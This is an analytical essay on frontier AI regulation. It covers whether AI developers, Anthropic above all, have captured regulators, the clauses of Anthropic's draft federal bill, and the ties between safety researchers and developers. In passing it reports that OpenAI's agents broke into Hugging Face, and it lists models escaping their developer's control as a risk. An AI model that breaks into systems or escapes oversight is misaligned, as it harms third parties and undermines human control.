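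The frameworks are the best test of whether the practice needed federal support, because for most of 2025 no American law required the largest American developers to have one. They kept publishing and revising their frameworks, though some revisions weakened them. Federal support evidently wasn't necessary. This doesn't show that the practice can survive without any government support, since the companies already knew that the EU's rules were coming and that California was likely to try again to legislate.

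Compulsory reporting to Washington depended entirely on the president. Safety researchers could recommend reporting and companies could volunteer to do it, but neither could force an unwilling company to report. Government testing also depended on federal support, but it survived the change of president because its purpose shifted from AI safety to national security. Much of it became secret during that shift.

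Co-production predicts that a new political order will change the knowledge as well as the rules, and in this case it did. Trump's officials kept the researchers' category of frontier models but changed how the government decides which models belong in it. The June order regulates access to "covered frontier models", and the accord is about "frontier responsibilities", even though Trump also signed an order on 29 September making agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In 2023 a company, a professor or a journalist could use a published number to work out where the company stood. Under the NSA's scheme, an intelligence official designates covered frontier models using a classified test that an evaluator at METR or a regulator in California cannot repeat.

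## Regulatory capture: definitions, evidence and replies

Officials showed the rules for covered frontier models to a few companies and hid them from everyone else, and this kind of secrecy makes people suspect that the companies are running the scheme. Critics have accused AI developers of regulatory capture since 2023, but they disagree about what the developers want. Some believe the largest companies want rules too strict for smaller rivals to survive, while others believe they want mild rules in place of real regulation.

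### What a critic has to prove

In the classic account of regulatory capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit. Governments can hand out money, support prices and keep newcomers out, and companies have the most reason to seek those favours. A passenger loses a few dollars to a protected airline and hardly notices, while the airline's managers have much more money at stake. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American air travel, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

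On Stigler's theory capture is normal, which makes the theory hard to use against any particular rule. Hotels may support a fire code because it reassures their guests, and the guests are still safer. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter standard. For them, capture happens when an industry, by its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A critic who uses the word in this sense has to defend three premises:

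1. There is an identifiable public interest that the policy should serve.
2. The policy departs from that interest, towards what the industry wants.
3. The industry's own action caused the departure.

Industry influence alone doesn't meet this standard. Anthropic's wording in California's SB 53, for example, is good evidence of influence but doesn't establish the second or third premise. Causation is usually the hardest to prove, because officials often have their own reasons for a choice that companies also wanted.

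Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, in which regulation still does some good but less than it would without the industry's interference. Carpenter adds the idea of corrosive capture, in which companies weaken rules instead of using them against competitors. Critics of AI developers have alleged both corrosive capture and the kind of protection from competition that Stigler saw in the airlines.

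### Too heavy or too weak

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, thinks Anthropic wants protection from competitors. In October 2025 he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts. In May of that year he had called job losses and loss of control legitimate worries, but said people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence.

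By August 2026 Sacks was criticising the standards body that Amodei and Demis Hassabis favoured, which was modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would have to wait for approval, that China would win and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar criticism of Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he thought that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep competitors out.

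A queue alone doesn't favour incumbents, because it most hinders the company with the most to release. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture therefore depends on rules that delay newcomers more than they delay Anthropic or Google. California and New York instead put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and neither state's law requires a licence. Sacks also described the planned standards body as an agency that would report to the government, whereas the developers now hope to launch it without government oversight. His charge fits the NSA's testing scheme better, because small developers fear that customers will prefer the closed models the agency reviews. But the administration Sacks had served introduced that scheme, and he had pressed Silicon Valley's objections to an earlier version of the order behind it.

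In 2023, the AI Now Institute and its allies had the opposite worry, that too much was being left to the companies' discretion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but noted that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

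Some safety researchers now make this charge too. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue that nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a future model will be. In an essay quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, they warn that if regulators approve models one at a time anyway, companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

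If rules are a substitute for real regulation, strict bills should fail, milder ones should pass with the companies' consent, and the companies should keep control of what the rules require. California's experience roughly fits this pattern. Three of the largest developers opposed SB 1047, while leading developers did not publicly oppose SB 53, which lets them set their own thresholds. This supports the charge but does not prove it, because the same thing could have happened if legislators had simply settled for what a cautious governor would sign.

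A single rule could in principle both shut out rivals and demand almost nothing of established companies. A duty to write a long safety framework adds almost no work for a company that already has one, but it could take a newcomer's small staff months. Revenue thresholds remove most of that burden, so anyone who accuses SB 53 of both faults would have to identify a small company that it burdens.

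### Three studies of industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about industry influence in the United States. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. That puts them closer to AI Now than to Sacks. These were the channels of influence they mentioned most often:

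| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and argue for particular policies | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence research and researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Control what policymakers can find out | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefit from officials' regard for the industry's people | 7 |
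| Media capture | Influence what the press reports | 7 |

Interviews are a good way to discover channels that leave no public record, but they can't show how often companies use a channel or whether it works. The fifteen experts who mentioned agenda-setting may have watched it happen, or they may all have read the same articles. The order of the table is also hard to interpret, because lobbying of officials might change more laws than agenda-setting even though fewer experts mentioned it. The interviews took place before SB 53 and the change of president, when a federal law modelled on industry proposals looked more likely than it did a year later.

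Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and analysed 100 news articles for signs of them. The list gives researchers a common vocabulary, and the analysis shows how many different tactics journalists have reported. But journalists write about lobbying that has been exposed or looks scandalous, so a sample of their articles will miss influence that nobody noticed and the many meetings that changed nothing. An article can show that a company pressed for a change without showing that the change hurt the public or that the pressure produced it. Calling each reported tactic a mechanism of capture therefore assumes the second and third of Carpenter and Moss's premises.

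Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, focus on companies' technology instead of their lobbying, and argue that companies can use protective techniques to avoid or reshape the law. For example, a company might train a model on synthetic data, which is generated to resemble real records, and then argue that privacy law no longer applies. Yew and Judge think safety evaluations and alignment techniques can work in a related way, by drawing regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

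Yew and Judge's argument is the most relevant of the three to scaling policies, because it explains how sincere technical work could displace regulation. It analyses what these techniques make possible, so it doesn't show how often regulators have dropped a stricter rule because a company offered them an evaluation. The evidence from frontier AI is mixed. Companies' own tests did become the centre of California's SB 53, as Yew and Judge would expect, but the law also introduced penalties for breaking promises that companies could previously break without legal consequence.

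None of these studies traces a single rule from draft to statute to see who changed it. California's records make this possible for the annual outside audits that legislators cut from SB 53. The governor's own experts wanted independent checks, and their advice is a reasonable guide to the public interest. Cutting the audits moved the law away from that advice and towards what the trade associations wanted. Legislators made the cut to meet opponents' concerns, which is some evidence that the opposition caused it.

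This is stronger evidence of capture than shared wording is, but it supports only the weak form. The law still does some good without the audits, which would not have begun until 2030. Legislators also had to satisfy a governor who had vetoed the previous bill, and he might have wanted the cuts even if no company had asked for them. In 2026 California passed two laws on outside verifiers and auditors, which makes it harder to argue that industry *repeatedly* got its way there.

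### Did companies invent the danger?

In many popular versions of the charge, companies talk about catastrophe to sell their products, distract the public or ban their competitors. The blogger Scott Alexander calls all of these stories "clearly false" and gives three arguments in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

Alexander's first reply is that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented work at major AI conferences. More than half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10 per cent or higher, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Two of the three scientists famous for inventing deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now warn the public. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Alexander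 also cites people who gave up money to speak, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI.

Some of this evidence is less independent than it looks. Hinton began his warnings just after leaving Google, and Kokotajlo has written forecasts with Alexander. Researchers who worry about the subject may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. Even so, companies clearly did not invent the belief.

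Alexander's second argument is that Amodei probably didn't make up his concerns about AI safety to protect his company, because he voiced them for years before he owned one. Amodei was debating the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he hoped competing organisations could learn to cooperate on safety.

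The third argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Events since the summer of 2026 support this argument. A company that tells politicians its product could escape control may persuade them to ban it, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI. Caution has also hurt Anthropic commercially. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead to keep to its mission, and Google released four models in the weeks around Anthropic's latest delay.

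These arguments are strong against the idea of a hoax but much weaker against capture, because capture doesn't require anyone to lie. The economist Bruce Yandle made this point in 1983 with a story about alcohol laws. Baptists campaigned to close liquor shops on Sundays because they sincerely thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same laws because they could sell illegally while the shops were shut. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires the industry to intend the policy, but industry leaders may honestly believe that the policy is good for everyone.

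In AI, one person can play both parts. Amodei argues that Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top" on safety by setting an example that helps it recruit staff and win customers, so that rivals have to match it. He admits that this works better for the leading company, though being ahead also speeds up the whole field. On this theory, Anthropic's commercial success is good for public safety. That may be true, and Amodei evidently believes it, but it means that a legislator can't judge from his sincerity whether a particular clause serves the public or the company. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts much of Amodei's account of how companies influence one another, but still thinks the trade-off is a bad one because he regards even Anthropic's standards as "woefully inadequate".

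#### When the accusation serves an industry

Companies that oppose regulation also benefit from calling it capture. The accusation makes opposition to a safety law sound like a defence of small business, and it appeals to people who distrust large corporations. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen used Yandle's story to cast AI executives who asked for regulation as bootleggers hoping for a government-protected cartel. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups and later became a main donor to the political committee Leading the Future.

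Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make either Andreessen or Amodei wrong. But a reader who discounts Anthropic's support for a rule because the company might profit should discount Andreessen's opposition for the same reason. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) mentions accusations of capture as something Anthropic has put up with for supporting regulation. This framing is convenient for Anthropic because it turns criticism of particular clauses into evidence of the company's good character. Examining the clauses themselves avoids both problems.

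### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's principles

Until 2026 Anthropic had mostly asked for laws requiring disclosure. In June it published its Advanced AI Framework, and Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough. Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models carried real risks for banks, infrastructure and national security. He wanted qualified outsiders to test models before release, much as the American aviation regulator requires aircraft inspections, and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw dangerous models.

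On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic's representatives had privately shown members of Congress a draft bill. A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the proposals in the framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Outsiders would test models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help improve later ones. The last principle ties the pace of development to the progress of safeguards.

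| | June framework and essay | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Developers hire at least one independent evaluator | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department, and developers may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result | Government agencies or licensed outsiders run compulsory tests, and evaluators also work inside companies |
| Power to block | An agency can block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk | A federal judge can halt a model at the Commerce Department's request, if the danger is imminent and very large | The government can block release or training under defined conditions |
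| State law | States keep full authority unless Congress passes a strong federal law | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Federal law is mainly a minimum, and states may go further in most areas |

The draft bill protects the public least of the three on blocking and state law. It is also the only one Anthropic had turned into legislative text, so Carpenter and Moss's premises matter most to it.

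#### Who has to obey

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The government would review these thresholds at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on what models can do.

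A law in the public interest should, fairly clearly, cover every model that could cause a catastrophe and leave everyone else alone. The proposed compute threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law and, as Broadband Breakfast notes, in the FRONTIER Act. The financial conditions would let a small company train a dangerous model without any of these duties, but that gap would help Anthropic's challengers more than Anthropic.

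Le Pogam's complaint is most convincing for a company just below the threshold, which would take on all the duties just as it started to compete seriously. But a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford lawyers. It would also be hard to show that Anthropic caused this part of the policy, because California had adopted the $500 million figure in 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan reused it in the draft they released on 4 June 2026, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes.

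The waiting period in the November principles could protect the leading developers or hold them back, depending on which models have to wait. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies only to a new model that advances the frontier, and it exempts safety work. A law written that way would hold back whoever was ahead while followers kept working. If the law instead made every large developer observe a waiting period for each new model, the leader would keep its lead, and challengers would find it harder to catch up by automating their research. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI objects instead that the proposed periods are too short to stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

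#### Who does the checking

The public needs evaluators who can report a failure without losing their income. Under the draft bill, evaluators would review each developer regularly and would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent danger. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that developers could pay evaluators directly, provided that the fee didn't depend on the findings. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time unless someone else makes the choice.

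Obernolte and Trahan's June draft was stricter, requiring licensed auditors to check compliance every six months with full access to the company's records, staff and systems. The comparison suggests that Anthropic's draft favoured Anthropic over the public interest, but only moderately, since no American law in force requires any outside evaluation of a frontier model.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes much further, claiming that Anthropic, its investors and its founders' associates would directly control the institutions that do the checking. Safety organisations and developers do share donors, friends and former colleagues, but these ties don't amount to control, and METR contradicted Anthropic in writing about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. The November principles would also let government agencies run the tests themselves or license others to run them,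 which a company trying to keep the work among its friends would be unlikely to propose.

Developers would benefit from a weak test as much as from a friendly tester. Mowshowitz points out that the major developers already test their models and let outsiders test them. A law requiring this would change little unless a bad result had consequences. He also doubts that anyone can write a requirement for risk reports that would stop a determined company from complying in form only.

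#### Who can stop a model

The draft bill best fits the charge of capture in its limits on when the government could block a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and that the bill would forbid every other federal agency to suspend one.

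The figures come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a developer must plan for and describe in public. Anthropic's draft uses almost the same figures as the minimum harm that would justify stopping a model, and adds that the danger must be imminent. None of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 did that much harm. To stop a model under the draft after the Hugging Face attack, the government would have had to persuade a judge that something far worse was about to happen, using tests that rarely support such a confident prediction.

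Anthropic had an obvious interest in this clause. According to CNA, the US government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The company could reply that the public also benefits from protection against arbitrary orders. Judge Lin had ruled in August that officials unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them, and an administration that can halt a model without going to court can use that power against its critics. This is a good reason to involve a judge, but it doesn't justify making the judge wait until catastrophe is imminent, since a court could apply a lower standard just as fairly.

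The November principles reverse most of this. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that under them the government could block training as well as deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Such a rule would restrict Anthropic more than anything in American law does, so it would be very hard to describe as a shift towards the industry's interest.

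#### What happens to state laws

The draft would override the core of the California and New York laws, as well as the compulsory audits that Illinois has adopted, which it would replace with its own system of evaluators. Companies would gain a single set of rules. The public would also gain if the federal rules were stronger than the state ones, but it would lose states' ability to respond when Congress was slow.

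In June, Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The draft is consistent with that position only if the draft itself counts as a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That bill would also override state laws, but it would exempt laws of general application, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors and states' own purchasing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

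Anthropic didn't invent the idea of overriding state laws. Congress had considered it in 2025, when Amodei opposed it publicly, and technology trade groups had lobbied for it since. Amodei's November essay returns to something like his earlier position, because it asks for a federal law that is "a floor rather than a ceiling". He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly, even if they have followed every safety rule. A company seeking protection would more likely ask for immunity in exchange for compliance, which is one of the most valuable things a regulated industry can get from a legislature.

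#### A draft is not a law

Congress has not passed any of these texts. Carpenter and Moss define capture as something that happens to regulation, so a bill that a company hands to a few legislators is at most an attempt at capture. That attempt may already have failed. Eleven days before Amodei's essay appeared, Trahan announced that her own bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

Anthropic disputes that the draft showed what the company wanted. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said that congressional offices had asked to see the framework as a bill, that Anthropic had shared it with only a few of them, and that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. He added that Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand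 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that anyone who circulates a bill is understood to be asking for what it contains.

Cimino's explanation accounts for the missing waiting period, which Amodei proposed only later, but not for the narrow power to block models, since Amodei had asked for a broader one in June. Between his essay and the draft, a proposal that would have restrained Anthropic became one that mostly restrained the government. The change could have come from a lawyer's caution, a guess about what Republicans would accept, or a deliberate choice to ask for less than Amodei had promised.

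Bullock believes the gap between Anthropic's lobbying and its leader's essays was deliberate. After the November essay, he wrote that the lobbying was consistent with a company that wants to race towards self-improving AI "with as little oversight from democratically accountable bodies as possible". He is right that Anthropic's only known federal bill fell well short of the essays. But he overstates the record, since the company also supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois when it could have stayed silent.

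Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will in practice fight strong legislation. To give Anthropic a chance to prove him wrong, he has proposed that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Democrats take control of both houses in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), so some legislators should soon be willing to write such a bill.

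## Cultural capture: whether close ties shape safety researchers' judgement

Legislators who turn Amodei's principles into a bill will ask safety researchers whether it is strong enough. Some researchers have worked for a developer, and others have friends, former colleagues or a spouse at one. These ties could affect their advice without any bribes or threats, an effect known as cultural capture. The idea comes from research on American bank regulators, and seven of the 17 experts in Wei's interviews mentioned it.

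### Kwak's account of the bank regulators

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) asked why federal agencies so often took the banks' side in the two decades before the 2007–2009 crisis. In one of his cases, Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the litigation, the federal agency that supervises national banks proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest. Under that rule, her fees were subject only to the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business because the state's rules suited it. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency, and Citibank won.

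Officials could honestly defend that rule, because exempting banks from fifty sets of fee limits might make credit cheaper. Kwak suggests that three social pressures made regulators more willing to accept what the banks told them, but he doesn't claim that the banks had bought the regulators.

One is group identity. When experimenters sort strangers into groups at random, members trust one another more than they trust outsiders. Kwak describes a visit to a large financial institution in 2010 by people setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive mistook a bank regulator's employee for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you." Bank regulators usually station staff inside the largest institutions.

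Status is a separate influence, because people defer to those they admire even on unrelated subjects. In one experiment, players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz got better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were effectively random. Bankers had status because they were wealthy and glamorous and had several Nobel-winning economists on their side.

Relationships matter because people care about the opinions of those they meet regularly. A study of supermarket cashiers found that they worked faster when productive colleagues could watch them, but not when they rarely shared shifts with those colleagues. Bank lobbyists had enough staff to meet regulators often. In early 2011 the head of the agency that regulates derivatives said over 90 per cent of its 475 recent meetings were probably with large institutions or corporations.

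The experiments show that these pressures exist, but not that they changed any bank rule. Kwak expects them to matter most where regulators resemble the industry's people and know them socially, where the industry has high status and an appealing purpose, and where the issues are so technical that officials rely on people they trust. All of this is true of frontier AI. But Kwak also notes that staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, unlike bank regulators, tend to join because they want to protect the environment, which makes them less likely to identify with industry. Safety researchers join their field for a similar reason, but many of them think Anthropic shares their mission, while few environmental officials think that of an oil company.

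### Telling it apart from money and from good arguments

An evaluator might accept a developer's claim that a model is safe enough to release because they fear losing income, find the evidence convincing, or trust the developer's staff more than the evidence justifies. Kwak's account suggests that what would change the evaluator's mind depends on which of these reasons applies.

| Explanation | Why the evaluator agrees | What would change the evaluator's mind |
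|---|---|---|
| Financial dependence | Fear of losing a salary, grant or shares | A better offer, or an income that doesn't depend on the developer |
| Persuasion | The evidence seems good | Better evidence, whoever presents it |
| Cultural capture | The evaluator identifies with, admires or knows the people making the claim | Neither money nor argument works easily |

Cultural capture is harder to identify in real people. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) said that the hard part had been distinguishing it from "plain old ideology", meaning officials who act on their own view of the world. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them, and that data on social ties are hard to find. Kwak also applied the idea to regulators, whereas most safety researchers only advise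 regulators or test models, so a captured researcher affects the public only if officials listen.

### The ties on record

People move between developers, non-profits and government in every direction. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (from which METR grew), and became head of safety at the US government's testing institute. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In November 2025, he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character.

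Two former White House advisers have also gone to work for developers. When they signed a public letter in July 2026, Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, was a consultant to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for President Trump, headed "strategic futures" at OpenAI. Rif Saurous signed the same letter as a Google scientist, and by November METR listed him on its staff. These moves show that the organisations hire from the same small group of people, but not that anyone's judgement changed.

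#### Checking a claim about METR's money

Coefficient Giving is the community's best-known shared funder. Transformer reports that Coefficient has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals working on what the funder calls "navigating transformative AI".

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR, and that Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Dario's sister Daniela Amodei. The magazine is right about Karnofsky but probably out of date about the money. METR names more than a dozen funders in its current statement, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is among them, although the list ends with "many others". Open Philanthropy did give the Alignment Research Center $265,000 in March 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment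 Research Center*, and Longterm Wiki records another $1.25 million that November. Both grants were for general support, so they don't show how much reached the evaluation team that became METR.

METR disclosed a closer tie, which the magazine doesn't mention. METR's page *Holden Karnofsky* says he used to be an unpaid adviser to METR and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. An older, undated version of the page shows he held the role while he was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy. An organisation that assessed Anthropic's models was therefore taking advice from the husband of Anthropic's president. Disclosure lets readers take such a tie into account, but it doesn't remove the tie's influence.

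METR has since become stricter about donations. In an older forum post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder Beth Barnes said that METR was open to limited donations from developers' employees, though not from senior decision-makers, and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations from any employee of a frontier developer. The rule doesn't mention investors. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records that Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, gave METR $548,000 in 2025, including matching funds.

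#### Shares and marriages

Shares are a financial tie, not a cultural one, but they make it harder to tell what caused an employee's view. Carlsmith's move started an argument about whether someone in his position should hold Anthropic shares. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* suggested that a warning might be more credible if it went against the speaker's financial interest, but thought it better to have no such interest when addressing the public. That seems right, because the public doesn't hear the warnings that shareholders decide to keep to themselves.

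Christiano's marriage, like Karnofsky's, bears on a public role. He tests AI models as a government official, and according to Transformer, he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, which funds outside safety groups.

### Identity, status and relationships in three cases

Embedded evaluators are the obvious place to look for an effect of group identity. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Kwak's "one of you" story comes from the same industry. If identity matters, METR's staff at Anthropic should become more lenient the longer they stay. The early evidence is against a quick change. METR had disagreed with Anthropic about the automated research threshold before the placement began, and Ajeya Cotra of METR afterwards went further and said the threshold seemed to have been crossed. But this is weak evidence, because the placement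 lasted only a few weeks and such loyalties would take years to form.

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, many safety researchers said publicly that it had broken its word. This counts against the idea that group identity makes them forgive Anthropic for things they would condemn at a company they felt less close to. Karnofsky defended the change, but he worked at Anthropic, so salary, family and genuine agreement could each explain his view.

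The popularity of mechanistic interpretability is a better example of status shaping judgement, since Dan Hendrycks had blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and grant-makers. Transformer adds that some language researchers complain of newcomers who ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent old methods. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the field's appeal, and two of the three attractions they listed were material: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of this work, so evidence can apparently outweigh prestige at a leading developer. But researchers who now leave the field because DeepMind pulled back will still be following status.

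The strongest evidence that relationships affect judgement is the admission in the Hugging Face report that METR's need for good working relationships with companies had affected some judgement calls. It is hard to tell whether personal ties or dependence caused this, because METR needs developers' permission to do its work and would have a reason to be careful even if its staff disliked everyone at OpenAI. An evaluator with a legal right of access would be a cleaner test, because its staff could have friends at a developer without the evaluator depending on the company. Such friendships are common. Transformer reported that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a frontier developer.

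### The letter of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A week later, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that Buchanan and Ball signed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. A GitHub user copied the list of those who had signed that day, when there were 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by early August.

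On one reading, the letter shows independence. Employees were inviting a government to gain power over their own industry, and 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, perhaps because they feared trouble at work. Some wrote comments that their employers were unlikely to have approved. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, saying the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" for the industry to try to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them.

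On the other reading, the employees were agreeing with their bosses and took little risk by signing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Amodei and four of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer. Two of the employers endorsed the letter. OpenAI said in a statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman saying much the same on a podcast.

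The signatories also asked nothing of their employers. They wanted the option to slow down, not an actual slowdown, and argued that competition stops any company from slowing alone. That may well be true, but it also gives every company an excuse not to go first. Earlier letters suggest that executives prefer this kind of request. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Elon Musk was the only AI company leader to sign a 2023 call for a pause, while others signed a statement about extinction risk that proposed no restrictions.

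Neither reading is clearly right. Staff and executives had just learned of the same alarming attack, which could have persuaded both groups of the same view. Two non-profits also helped to organise the letter, so management didn't simply write it for its staff. One was Encode, whose Nathan Calvin is among Anthropic's sharper critics. Four months later Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for the government, which makes Amodei's signature look sincere. But the delay doesn't show what his employees would have said if he had refused to sign.

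Letters in which staff demand something from their employer are better evidence of independence. According to AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims about AI, current and former employees asked AI companies in June 2024 to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk, set up anonymous reporting, accept criticism and not retaliate against people who went public as a last resort. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for the work that Anthropic had refused. These letters show that developers' staff can oppose their managers in large numbers. But the second letter was about surveillance and weapons, so it is weak evidence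 of how safety researchers judge a model their employer wants to release.

### Resignations and calls for a halt

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee. In September he resigned, warning that AI could kill all humans, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. Like Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI, he put money at risk to speak, which is hard to reconcile with any kind of capture.

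Other resignations are weaker evidence. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining publicly that safety had lost out to products, then joined Anthropic, where he was still working when he signed the July letter. He was clearly independent of OpenAI, but not of the industry. And if the most worried people resign, the remaining staff will agree with management more than before, even if nobody has changed their mind.

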